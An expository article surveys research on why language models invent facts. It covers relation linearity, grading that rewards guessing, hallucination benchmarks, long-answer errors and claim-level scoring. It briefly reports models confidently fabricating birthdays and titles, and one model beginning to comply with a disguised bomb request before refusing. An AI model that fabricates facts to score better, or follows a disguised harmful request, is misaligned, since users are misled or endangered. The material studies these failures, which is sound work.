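A familiar name can lead a model to answer without the necessary information. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, first posted in January 2026, Lu, Liu and colleagues found that the kind of fact matters too. They tested 15 relations, such as the country a landmark is in or the chief executive of a company. For each relation, they made up 200 subjects and asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about them. Since the subjects didn't exist, any specific answer counted as invented. One model placed the fictitious star Bolo-03459 in the constellation Scorpius, and another answer named Golan Vekstein as the head of Dalete Systems.

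The researchers expected more invented answers for "linear" relations. Inside a model, a list of numbers represents each subject and each answer. A relation is linear if one fixed formula roughly converts any subject's numbers, s, into those of its answer, o:

o ≈ W s + b

Here W is a table of numbers and b is a list of numbers, and both stay the same for the whole relation. Lu and colleagues fitted this formula to real examples, such as actual landmarks and their countries, and tested it on examples they had held back. They propose that such a formula gives the model a shortcut to a plausible answer, even for a subject that doesn't exist. For a relation without a good formula, the model has to rely more on information about the particular subject, and may decline to answer if it has none.

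The results fit this idea. Across the four models, the correlation between a relation's linearity and its rate of invented answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, where 0 means no linear association and 1 means a perfect one. In one set of example scores, the relations linking landmarks to their countries and stars to their constellations had linearity above 0.9, compared with 0.62 for the relation linking companies to their chief executives.

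A simpler explanation is that linear relations often have fewer possible answers. There are only 88 constellations, so guessing one is easy, while almost any name could belong to a chief executive. When Lu and colleagues controlled for the effective number of different answers, the association remained positive but was no longer statistically significant. It survived most of their other controls. They did not change the models' internal states to test the proposed shortcut, so the evidence for it is only correlational.

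The instructions had a much larger effect than the relation. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-7B to answer with a single short phrase, it invented an answer to 87% of the questions. Without that instruction the rate was 27%, and when they told it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, the rate was zero. The other three models also invented far fewer answers under the last instruction. The questions were about fictitious subjects, however, and Fan and colleagues found that models guess more readily about real but obscure ones.

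Lu and colleagues also asked models about real people and things. When the relation was linear, wrong answers were more often of the right type. One model, when asked who developed the iISO flash shoe, a camera fitting, answered Nike, which is wrong but is a company that makes products. If a model names the wrong country for a landmark, a reader has no reason to be suspicious, because the answer is still a country.

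### After the first word

All these experiments concern short answers, and most look at the moment before the answer begins. A model may also switch between refusing and answering later. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), Kazei altered the internal state of Qwen3-1.7B just before its first token, and could make every response open like a refusal. Only about a third of those responses declined, while the rest went on to supply an answer. Adding the opening word as text instead produced the same proportion of refusals. Nguyen and colleagues found that the first token is a good guide to the rest of the response when the model generates it without intervention, but forcing that token doesn't determine what follows.

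When Kazei pushed the state in the opposite direction, most refusals turned into false answers, while correct answers stayed correct. This suggests that the push controlled whether the model attempted an answer, without changing its stored information.

A birthday in the middle of a biography is different because the model has already committed to answering before it reaches "born on", perhaps several sentences before. The name is familiar and most of the surrounding facts are right. If the "can't answer" features respond mainly to the name, they may well stay inhibited even when the model has no information about the date. Refusing at that point would also mean interrupting a sentence. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude began to comply with a disguised request for bomb-making instructions and could switch to a refusal only after finishing a grammatical sentence.

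This is a reasonable inference, but these studies did not test it. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions. The question about Karpathy's papers is answerable, and questions about a person's birthday usually are too. A direct test would measure the "can't answer" features at each date and title in a long biography and compare the results for true and false details.

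## Why models guess a birthday they do not know

Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a paper by someone whose name it didn't recognise. Other models guess in that situation, even when the user tells them not to. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

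The example comes from the research paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which Kalai wrote with Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang in September 2025. They also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation:

| | Title | Year | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual dissertation | "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" | 2001 | Carnegie Mellon |
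| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | 2002 | Carnegie Mellon |
| DeepSeek (R1) | "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | 2005 | Harvard |
| Llama 4 Scout | "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | 2007 | MIT |

ChatGPT's answer is a typical fabricated specific. The university and field are right and the year is off by only one, but the title is made up.

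Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces errors like these even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing.

### Writing true statements and recognising them

The first part of the argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. It uses a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to accept statements with a probability above 1/|E| and reject the rest.

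Suppose that this rule wrongly accepts a fraction f of the errors and wrongly rejects a fraction g of the valid statements. Both kinds of mistake affect what the model writes:

- Each wrongly accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, and there are f × |E| of them. Together they make up at least a fraction f of the model's output.
- The wrongly rejected statements make up a fraction g of the training text. Pretraining leads the model to write statements below the threshold about as often as the text contains them, so they make up about g of its output too. Few of them can be valid, because errors far outnumber valid statements and each statement below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

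The model's error rate is therefore at least about f + g. Its misclassification rate on the half-and-half test is (f + g)/2, so

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model's output and the training text fall above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues expect pretraining to make δ small. If the gap were large, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by some factor, then rescaling so that they still summed to 1, would make the training text more probable. Training should already have made so simple an improvement.

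A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true, and a small δ is a weak form of calibration. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would imitate the training text very poorly and have a large δ. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which are models that have only been pretrained. Their example of a system that never hallucinates is a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached, which replies "I don't know" to any other question.

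The proof applies equally to models that write one word at a time and to systems that produce whole documents at once. A model's tendency to follow "born on" with a date may explain only why the error takes the form of a date.

### Facts that follow no pattern

A model can't work out a person's birthday by reasoning, because nothing in the person's name, job or publications indicates the day. If it didn't learn the date from its training text, it has to guess. Spelling, by contrast, has patterns that models can learn from examples, so they rarely make spelling mistakes. Models can also improve at tasks that have a method, such as counting letters. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas the company's reasoning model, R1, counted letters reliably by spelling the word out first.

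To predict how often a model will have to guess, we need to know what share of the facts people ask about are missing from the training text. We can't count the missing facts, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share from the facts that appear exactly once. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she saw only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. If she had seen every species many times, a new one would be unlikely.

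Kalai and colleagues apply this to training text. Let s be the share of training examples whose question gets an answer nowhere else in the text, N the number of examples, and m the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Facts that a model saw only once help estimate how often questions will concern facts it never saw. The model won't necessarily be wrong about a fact it saw once, since it may well have memorised it.

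The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, which is random, unrelated to the answers to other questions, and can be written in only one way. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors, though it may contain "I don't know", and that people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors in practice, where the training text contains mistakes and a fact can be worded in several ways.

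In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full formula gives a slightly lower figure. With 100 million training examples, 364 wrong dates for each person and perfect calibration (δ = 0), the second term is 2/364, or 0.5%, and the third is 1.5%, so the minimum error rate is 18%. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 11.8% and the minimum falls to 7.7%. The simple version of the rule is therefore accurate only for very large collections of text. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a well-calibrated method can have an error rate hardly above s. With 100 million examples, that rate would be at most 20.1%, so no proof from the same assumptions could raise the minimum by much.

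Birthdays fit these assumptions well, but dissertation titles are less random. Someone who knows Kalai's field can guess that his dissertation title mentions learning or algorithms, and all three chatbots' titles did.

### A test on which guessing costs nothing

After pretraining, developers could train a model to stop guessing. Kalai and colleagues think developers have too little reason to do so, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, and abstaining scores zero, so guessing raises the average score whenever the model has any chance of being right.

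On a test that asks for 1,000 birthdays about which a model has no information, a model that picks dates at random will get about 2.7 points and produce some 997 false birthdays. A model that declines every time will get zero and rank lower. This kind of marking also gives no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail, so "September 30" has a higher expected score than the vaguer "sometime in autumn".

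Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs), and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark answers out of ten, and under its instructions an answer with some invented facts may still score higher than an admission of ignorance.

They propose taking points off for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Let c be the penalty. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

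p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

points from answering, compared with zero from abstaining. To make answering worthwhile only when p is above some threshold t, we set this expression to zero at p = t. That gives t = (1 − t)c, or

c = t/(1 − t).

The threshold t is the break-even confidence, which also matters when scorers mark a long answer claim by claim. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and for t = 0.9 it is 9 points. (The paper also gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but this is a slip, because the formula gives 3.) Here are the expected scores for three separate questions about Ingrid Tveskog, the invented hydrologist, using the same invented probabilities as before:

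| Question | Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In which decade was she born? | 89% | 0.89 | 0.78 | −0.10 |
| In which year was she born? | 53% | 0.53 | 0.06 | −3.70 |
| On what date was she born? | 0.15% | 0.0015 | −1.00 | −8.99 |

With no penalty, the model should answer all three questions. At t = 0.5, it should give the decade and the year. At t = 0.9, it should decline all three, since even 89% is below the threshold.

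Exams penalised wrong answers long before AI benchmarks did. The American SAT and GRE once did so, and Kalai and colleagues also list several Indian entrance exams. Their new proposal is that questions state the confidence threshold for answering, and that mainstream benchmarks adopt this practice. Specialised hallucination tests already penalise errors, but they will have little effect if the benchmarks developers care most about reward guessing. Stating the threshold also makes the test fairer. Either a cautious model or a bold one could be right, depending on the penalty, so leaving it unstated makes their ranking depend on the marker's undisclosed choice.

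### Objections to the paper

Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing, but not how strongly developers respond to that reward. They did not train a model under two marking schemes and compare the results. Developers also have good reasons to reduce guessing whatever the benchmarks reward, since customers complain about false answers. It is plausible that benchmarks help hallucination persist, but the paper offers little direct evidence of how much they contribute.

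The theorem about facts seen once has a different limitation, which is that it covers base models, while people mostly use models that have been trained much further. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less well afterwards. Once a model is no longer calibrated, the minimum error rate may no longer apply, and the explanation for why it still guesses depends on the argument about marking.

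Long answers fit the theory poorly too. It can handle a biography only by counting the whole text as an error if any of it is false. Tveskog's biography, with its three false details, would count the same as one that was entirely false. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it would be natural to consider degrees of error here. They also acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" leave out other responses, such as hedging or asking the user a question, but they see including "I don't know" as an improvement on having only "right" and "wrong".

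Not every task should penalise mistakes. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, agrees that marking without penalties encourages models to attempt every question, and argues that a model should never make up facts. But it thinks attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as writing new software features. Kalai and colleagues, however, want to add confidence thresholds to SWE-bench, where automatic tests easily catch many bad repairs. They could answer that benchmark designers can set the threshold t to 0 and tell the model to make its best guess. Somebody would still have to pick a threshold for every task, and Kalai and colleagues accept that the choice may be somewhat arbitrary.

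Kalai and colleagues argue that letting models look facts up reduces errors but does not change the incentive to guess. When a search finds no birthday, right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess.

### How often current models guess

If benchmarks alone determined how much models guess, the leading ones should all behave in much the same way, but they differ enormously. AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, asks 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

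wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is a model's wrong answers as a share of all the questions it did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from three weeks earlier, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The GPT and Claude models ran at their "max" setting for reasoning effort, and the two Gemini models ran at "high", the highest that Argon offers.

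These rates are the shares of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't answer correctly. Opus 5.5 answered about 65% of the questions correctly, so a rate of 50% means that it got about 17% of all questions wrong. A low rate doesn't show that a model has much information. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

Artificial Analysis also calculates a net score, which amounts to the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for t = 0.5. We can use the published figures to estimate how three of the models would rank under other penalties:

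| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Net score (t = 0.5) | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17.3% | 65 | 48 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.6% | 58 | 54 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2.1% | 48 | 46 | 29 |

The choice of penalty matters a lot, since each of the three comes first under a different one. The last column is approximate because the penalty magnifies rounding errors, and a model told about a 9-point penalty might abstain more often.

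Artificial Analysis now also counts guessing in its general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination another 5%, so cutting the hallucination rate from 50% to 25% is worth as much as answering another 12.5% of the questions correctly. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, a penalty inside a ranking that developers already follow. Even so, the hallucination rate of OpenAI's top model rose between October and November, from 50% for GPT-6 Astra at max effort to 59% for its successor.

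### Knowing more, or knowing where knowledge ends

A penalty encourages a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, but this only works if the model can recognise those cases. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that models can do this well enough. They argue that models have become more accurate on factual questions mostly by learning more facts, and less by getting better at recognising which facts they lack.

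Their argument depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures it, here as the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. Yona and colleagues found AUROC values between 0.70 and 0.85 in most published studies of realistic factual questions. For biographies by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the range was 0.68 to 0.72.

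They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of questions wrong. Reducing its errors to 5% by abstaining would mean withholding 52% of its correct answers, leaving about 36 right answers per 100 questions instead of 75. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss would be negligible only at 0.95 or above. Developers are often unwilling to accept such losses, and Yona and colleagues think this is why models keep guessing.

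Results from real models partly support this. When Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the original AA-Omniscience in November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed its score mainly to its accuracy, which was 14 points higher than the previous best. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is a counterexample. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points, while figures from Artificial Analysis show that accuracy hardly changed, going from 56% to 55%. The newer model avoided wrong answers on about a sixth of all the questions and lost almost no right ones.

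Gemini 4 Argon guessed even less, but this time accuracy also fell. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 15% on the older version of the test, with accuracy 5 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's. On the newer version, the later Gemini 4 Carbon was 10 points more accurate than Argon, while the hallucination rate rose only from Argon's 4% to 11%. Both Gemini 4 models came out after Yona and colleagues wrote their paper. The tests and models differ too much for a direct comparison with the simulation, but these results suggest that a model can now guess rarely without giving up half of its correct answers.

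There is also some evidence that training can improve a model's awareness of its limits. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a way to train a model to say correctly whether it can answer a question. The researchers tested it on questions about fictional events, so that the model could not rely on familiar names. The model's score for distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't rose from 0.23 to 0.65, where 0 means no ability. Under the usual statistical assumptions, this corresponds roughly to an AUROC rising from 0.56 to 0.68, which is still at the low end of the range that Yona and colleagues consider inadequate.

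Some researchers think that models already contain better information about which of their answers are true than current methods can extract. Nguyen and colleagues give this view some support. They trained a small policy on a model's internal components, and it was better than the model itself at deciding when to answer. Yona and colleagues are sceptical that such a signal covers the whole range of obscure facts. They point out that probes trained to detect truth inside a model often fail on new kinds of question, and that training models to confess to deliberate rule-breaking did not teach them to confess to hallucinations.

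Yona and colleagues suggest that models should express uncertainty instead of always choosing between a confident answer and none. A model's wording should match how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays in three attempts, so by this standard it should have presented each as a guess. That requires the model to detect its own inconsistency, which is easier than detecting whether a date is true. To avoid constant hedging, which users may dislike, Yona and colleagues say that a model writing a long answer could flag only the doubtful date. This approach would not help with a false date that the model gives every time. They call that an "honest mistake" and expect that only more knowledge would correct it.

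## The same fact asked alone and inside a long answer

When a biography contains a false date, the model may lack the right date, or it may have it and fail to produce it. Asking for the date by itself is a simple way to find out. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) ran this test with 3,000 facts and 16 models in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. A model that got a fact wrong in a long answer usually also got it wrong when asked for it alone, but a sizeable minority of errors appeared only in the long answer.

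### Asking everything twice

Their test, SLAQ, covers 600 topics from Wikipedia, half from heavily viewed pages and half from rarely viewed ones. For each topic, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions and one long request for the same five facts, and the researchers checked them all by hand. On the Punic Wars, for example, the short questions include when the first war took place and what Hannibal famously crossed Italy with. The long request is to discuss the wars and cover all five points. The researchers tested open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the answers and agreed with a human marker on 92% of the short ones and about 95% of the long ones.

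Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right, both on the short questions and in the long answers, and all but the two smallest did better on the short questions. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues call a fact "aligned" if the model got it right both times or wrong both times, even if the two wrong answers differ. The First Punic War lasted from 264 to 241 BCE, so a model that answered "264 to 243 BCE" alone and "264 to 241 AD" in the long answer would count as aligned.

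Nearly every model had an alignment of 73–78%. If the two results were unrelated, a model that got 40% right in each form would have an alignment of only 52%. To separate shared successes from shared failures, the researchers also scored each fact +1 if the model got it right both times, −1 if it got it wrong both times and 0 otherwise. The average score was negative for every model, from −0.01 to −0.51. For instance, a model with an alignment of 75% and an average score of −0.25 gets 25% of facts right both times, 50% wrong both times and 25% right only once.

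The model got most of the mismatched facts right when asked about them alone and wrong in the long answer. Since 22–27% of facts were mismatched, this happened to at least 11% of all facts, and in these cases the model clearly had the information. Not all of them are fabrications, however, because the marking instructions also gave no credit for facts missing from the long answer.

### Later facts and runs of errors

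Accuracy in the long answers fell steadily with position, from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests gradually makes it harder for a model to retrieve facts. But o3-mini ordered the questions and may well have put the basic ones first. The researchers compared positions only within the long answers, so we can't tell whether the fifth question was also harder when asked alone.

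They also found that accuracy rose from 30% to 57% after four right answers in a row, and fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong ones. They interpret this as momentum, with errors causing more errors, but the same pattern would appear even if no answer affected the next. Suppose a model gets 70% of facts right on famous topics and 10% on obscure ones, with equal numbers of each. After four right answers, the topic is almost certainly famous, so the chance that the next is right is about 70%. After three wrong answers, the topic is probably obscure, and that chance is 12%.

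The researchers then switched off components one at a time in four of the smaller Qwen models to find which ones mattered for each answer, and compared the important components in the short and long forms. When both answers were right, the two sets shared 31.6% of their combined components on average, compared with 27.2% when only one was right. A simple classifier using several such measures could tell these two cases apart about three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time by guessing. So a model seems to process a fact somewhat differently when it fails in one form. This doesn't explain the failure, because producing two different answers would probably involve some different components anyway.

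### Three explanations for errors in longer answers

In SLAQ, the long request specifies which facts to include, but people who ask for a biography usually leave that choice to the model. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied this more common case by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. Factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. For 140 other subjects, such as viruses and films, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

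These seemingly small drops matter more because longer answers also contain more claims. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography has five times as many claims as a 100-word one and eight to nine times as many false ones. The instructions told the model to include only accurate information, but also to be comprehensive and write roughly the requested number of words, so it could not easily stop when it ran short of material.

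Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes, all on biographies.

**Earlier errors cause later ones.** The researchers marked each claim in a biography as 0 if it was supported and 1 if not, and checked whether errors clustered. For claims k places apart, they calculated the autocorrelation

r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²,

where x_t is the mark for claim number t and x̄ is the average mark in that biography. A value of zero means that an error gives no indication of whether the claim k places later is wrong. For neighbouring claims the value was about 0.1, and for claims further apart it was close to zero. Neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence, which might explain even this weak link. Subtracting each biography's own average also largely removes the difference between famous and obscure people, which could be why SLAQ found strong streaks and this study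 did not.

They then planted errors by changing a detail, such as a birth date or city, in the first sentence of each biography and having GPT-4o continue from the altered version. The first sentence's precision dropped from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the precision of everything after it went from 90.8% to 91.2%. In one case, the altered sentence placed the radio host Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati instead of Cleveland, and the model went straight on to describe his long-running show in Cleveland.

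The length of the preceding text made little difference to GPT-4o's precision in a test of whether a long context makes facts harder to keep straight. The model wrote a section on a person's early life or personal life, followed by 200 words on their career. Only the length of the first section varied. When the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, precision in the career section went from 92.5% to 92.3%. When the first section covered personal life instead, precision rose slightly as that section grew.

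**The model runs out of facts it has learned well.** In this test, the model wrote 400 words either about one topic or about two topics, with 200 words each. The researchers pooled the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics equally. Splitting the answer between two topics raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points across the three pairs of topics. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with one topic per answer and 88.3% with two.

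The experiments fairly clearly favour the third explanation, at least for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Answers of the same length contained more errors when the model had to go deeper into one subject. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers couldn't see which facts the model had learned or how well it had learned them. Running out of facts also can't easily explain why the models tested in SLAQ did worse on the long requests, because the short questions covered exactly the same facts.

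*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025), a study of image descriptions, also supports this. It reports that errors appeared earlier when the researchers cropped the image to about a third of its area, or supplied two sentences of description and asked for other details. Either change leaves the model with less to describe, so it presumably runs out of easy material sooner.

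### Errors at the end of a summary

Errors can gather at the end of a long answer even when the model has the facts in front of it, as when it summarises a document. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, then divided each summary into five equal parts and scored how well the document supported each part. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote long summaries of the longest Wikipedia articles, the scores from first part to last were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also tended to score lowest at the end. Mistral 7B mostly did not, and often scored lowest at the beginning.

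One possible cause is that a model attends more to its own text and less to the document as it writes. The attention patterns of Llama and Mistral fit this idea. In Llama, the summary's last sentence received nearly four times as much attention as its first or middle sentence, while in Mistral all three received similar attention. This is only a correlation across two models, but a remedy tested on Llama gave the idea some further support. When the researchers had Llama summarise the document in pieces and merge the results, the gap between the last part and the average of the others shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0.

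The scoring may exaggerate the decline. It compares each claim with one sentence of the document at a time, so an accurate closing remark that draws on several passages could score badly. Scores for human summaries of news articles recovered at the end, but those summaries may not have contained such remarks. In any case, Yang and colleagues measured misreadings of a supplied text, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that GPT-4o could recall career facts equally well after a longer opening.

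### The older idea of snowballing

Two years before these studies, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that a model sometimes makes a false claim that it can recognise as false. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and later to Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before it could work anything out, and then had to justify its choice. For example, it said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685.

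When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether any senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, it answered yes and named John P. Hale. Hale was a senator from New Hampshire, but when asked about his education in a new conversation, GPT-4 answered that he went to Bowdoin College. Overall, GPT-3.5 rejected 67% of its own false claims when checking them separately, GPT-4 87% and Llama 2 94%. The researchers called these errors "snowballed" because the model made them to stay consistent with an earlier mistake. When told to think step by step, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got all the senator questions right.

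Later experiments suggest that snowballing explains fewer of the errors in long answers than this result might imply. After a false "yes", the model has to name a senator to support it. A wrong birthday doesn't force further errors in a biography, and GPT-4o's biographies mostly stayed accurate after one.

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 faulty answers about obscure facts from three models, corrected the first wrong fact in each and had the model write the rest again. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, so the improvement didn't depend on giving the model the truth. The models got the first fact right in only 2 of the 111 cases when asked for it alone, so they usually couldn't readily give the right answer even outside the long answer.

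Errors do spread through long answers in some other tasks. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on tasks such as maths, logic and code, where every part of a long answer has one correct form. By altering earlier parts, they found that mistakes there led to more mistakes later, and that length caused a separate, limited loss of accuracy. Both findings disagree with the results for GPT-4o's biographies. The tasks may explain much of the difference, since a later line of code can depend on an earlier one far more than the date of a promotion depends on a birthday.

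### Wrong both times does not mean missing

Kim and colleagues' rephrased questions suggest that a model may have stored a fact even if it gets it wrong both alone and in a long answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the strongest had stored over 95% of them. Most failures were failures of recall, especially for rare facts and for questions that reversed the usual direction. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could make a model reliably give right answers that it had given only rarely, without teaching it new facts. SLAQ's small models probably lack more facts than the strongest models do, but some of the facts they get wrong both ways may also be failures of recall, so a model that "runs out" of facts may only be running out of those it can easily recall.

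Zhao and colleagues print five biographies by GPT-4o of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, which give his career as follows:

| Requested length | Appointed to the Jammu and Kashmir High Court | Became chief justice in Andhra Pradesh |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 1997 | February 2010 |
| 200 words | 1997 | 2009 |
| 300 words | 1997 | 2009 |
| 400 words | 7 March 1994 | 2009 |
| 500 words | 7 July 2000 | 19 February 2010 |

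The researchers mark 2009 as false. The model gave 2010 in the shortest and longest versions, so the error in between doesn't mean that it lacked this information. The dates of his first appointment look more like guesses. The three shorter versions give only a year, while the two longer ones add a day and a month, and their dates are six years apart.

### A biography that starts well

Suppose a long biography of Ingrid Tveskog, the invented hydrologist, opens with her correct nationality, field and training. It later gives 1958 as the year she joined the state water authority and 1990 as the year she retired, both made up. Earlier errors can't explain 1958, because everything before it is true. They could explain 1990, if the model picked a retirement date to fit the false starting date. The other two explanations could account for both years.

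Three tests would help to tell them apart. Here is what each explanation predicts for the retirement year:

| Explanation | Ask for the year alone | Move her career to the start | Correct 1958 and regenerate the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier errors cause later ones | Right | Still wrong, because 1958 still comes first | Right |
| Long context | Right | Right | Still wrong |
| Running out of well-known facts | Wrong, or different each time | Still wrong | Still wrong |

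The last test needs a control in which another false year replaces 1958, since Sadi and colleagues found that any replacement may help. The question about the year alone also needs to be asked several times in different wordings, because one wrong answer could be a failure of recall. If the model declines to answer, that would fit the third explanation, though a familiar name could make it guess here too.

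Sadi and colleagues' results are closest to the bottom row, as we would expect for obscure facts. It is puzzling that SLAQ's models got some facts right alone but wrong in the long answer. The obvious next experiment is to shuffle the five questions. If the models answer a question more accurately when it moves from fifth place to first, its position matters. If not, o3-mini probably put the hardest questions last.

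## How a biography is split into claims and scored

Zhao and colleagues measured GPT-4o's factual precision by splitting biographies it wrote into claims and checking each one. Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this method in *FActScore* (2023). They tested it on biographies because these consist mostly of definite statements that a checker can compare with Wikipedia.

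Checking each claim is more precise than checking whole sentences, though less simple. Sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

### FActScore step by step

Suppose a chatbot writes a long biography of Ingrid Tveskog, the invented hydrologist, and that she has a Wikipedia page. The automatic version of FActScore works like this:

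1. A program divides the biography into sentences and passes each one to a language model, along with examples of how to break a sentence into claims. Say this produces 40 claims.
2. For each claim, a search program picks out the five most relevant passages from Tveskog's Wikipedia page.
3. A language model reads the passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?" Say it accepts 30 claims.
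4. The biography's factual precision is the number of supported claims, S, divided by the number of all claims, T. Here that is 30/40, or 0.75.

A model's FActScore is the average of S/T over all the biographies that it agreed to write.

In the original study, people did most of this work. Freelancers corrected lists of claims drafted by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and other freelancers with fact-checking experience compared each claim with Wikipedia. This cost $4 per biography. When two people checked the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of its claims, depending on which model wrote it. Many disagreements were about what counts as support for a claim. For example, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer calls him an inventor, but he commercialised the metal detector rather than inventing it.

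An unsupported claim may be true but missing from Wikipedia. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and found that three were true. The method gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong birthday lowers the score as much as a wrong profession. It also can't detect true claims that mislead when put together.

### Refusals and short answers

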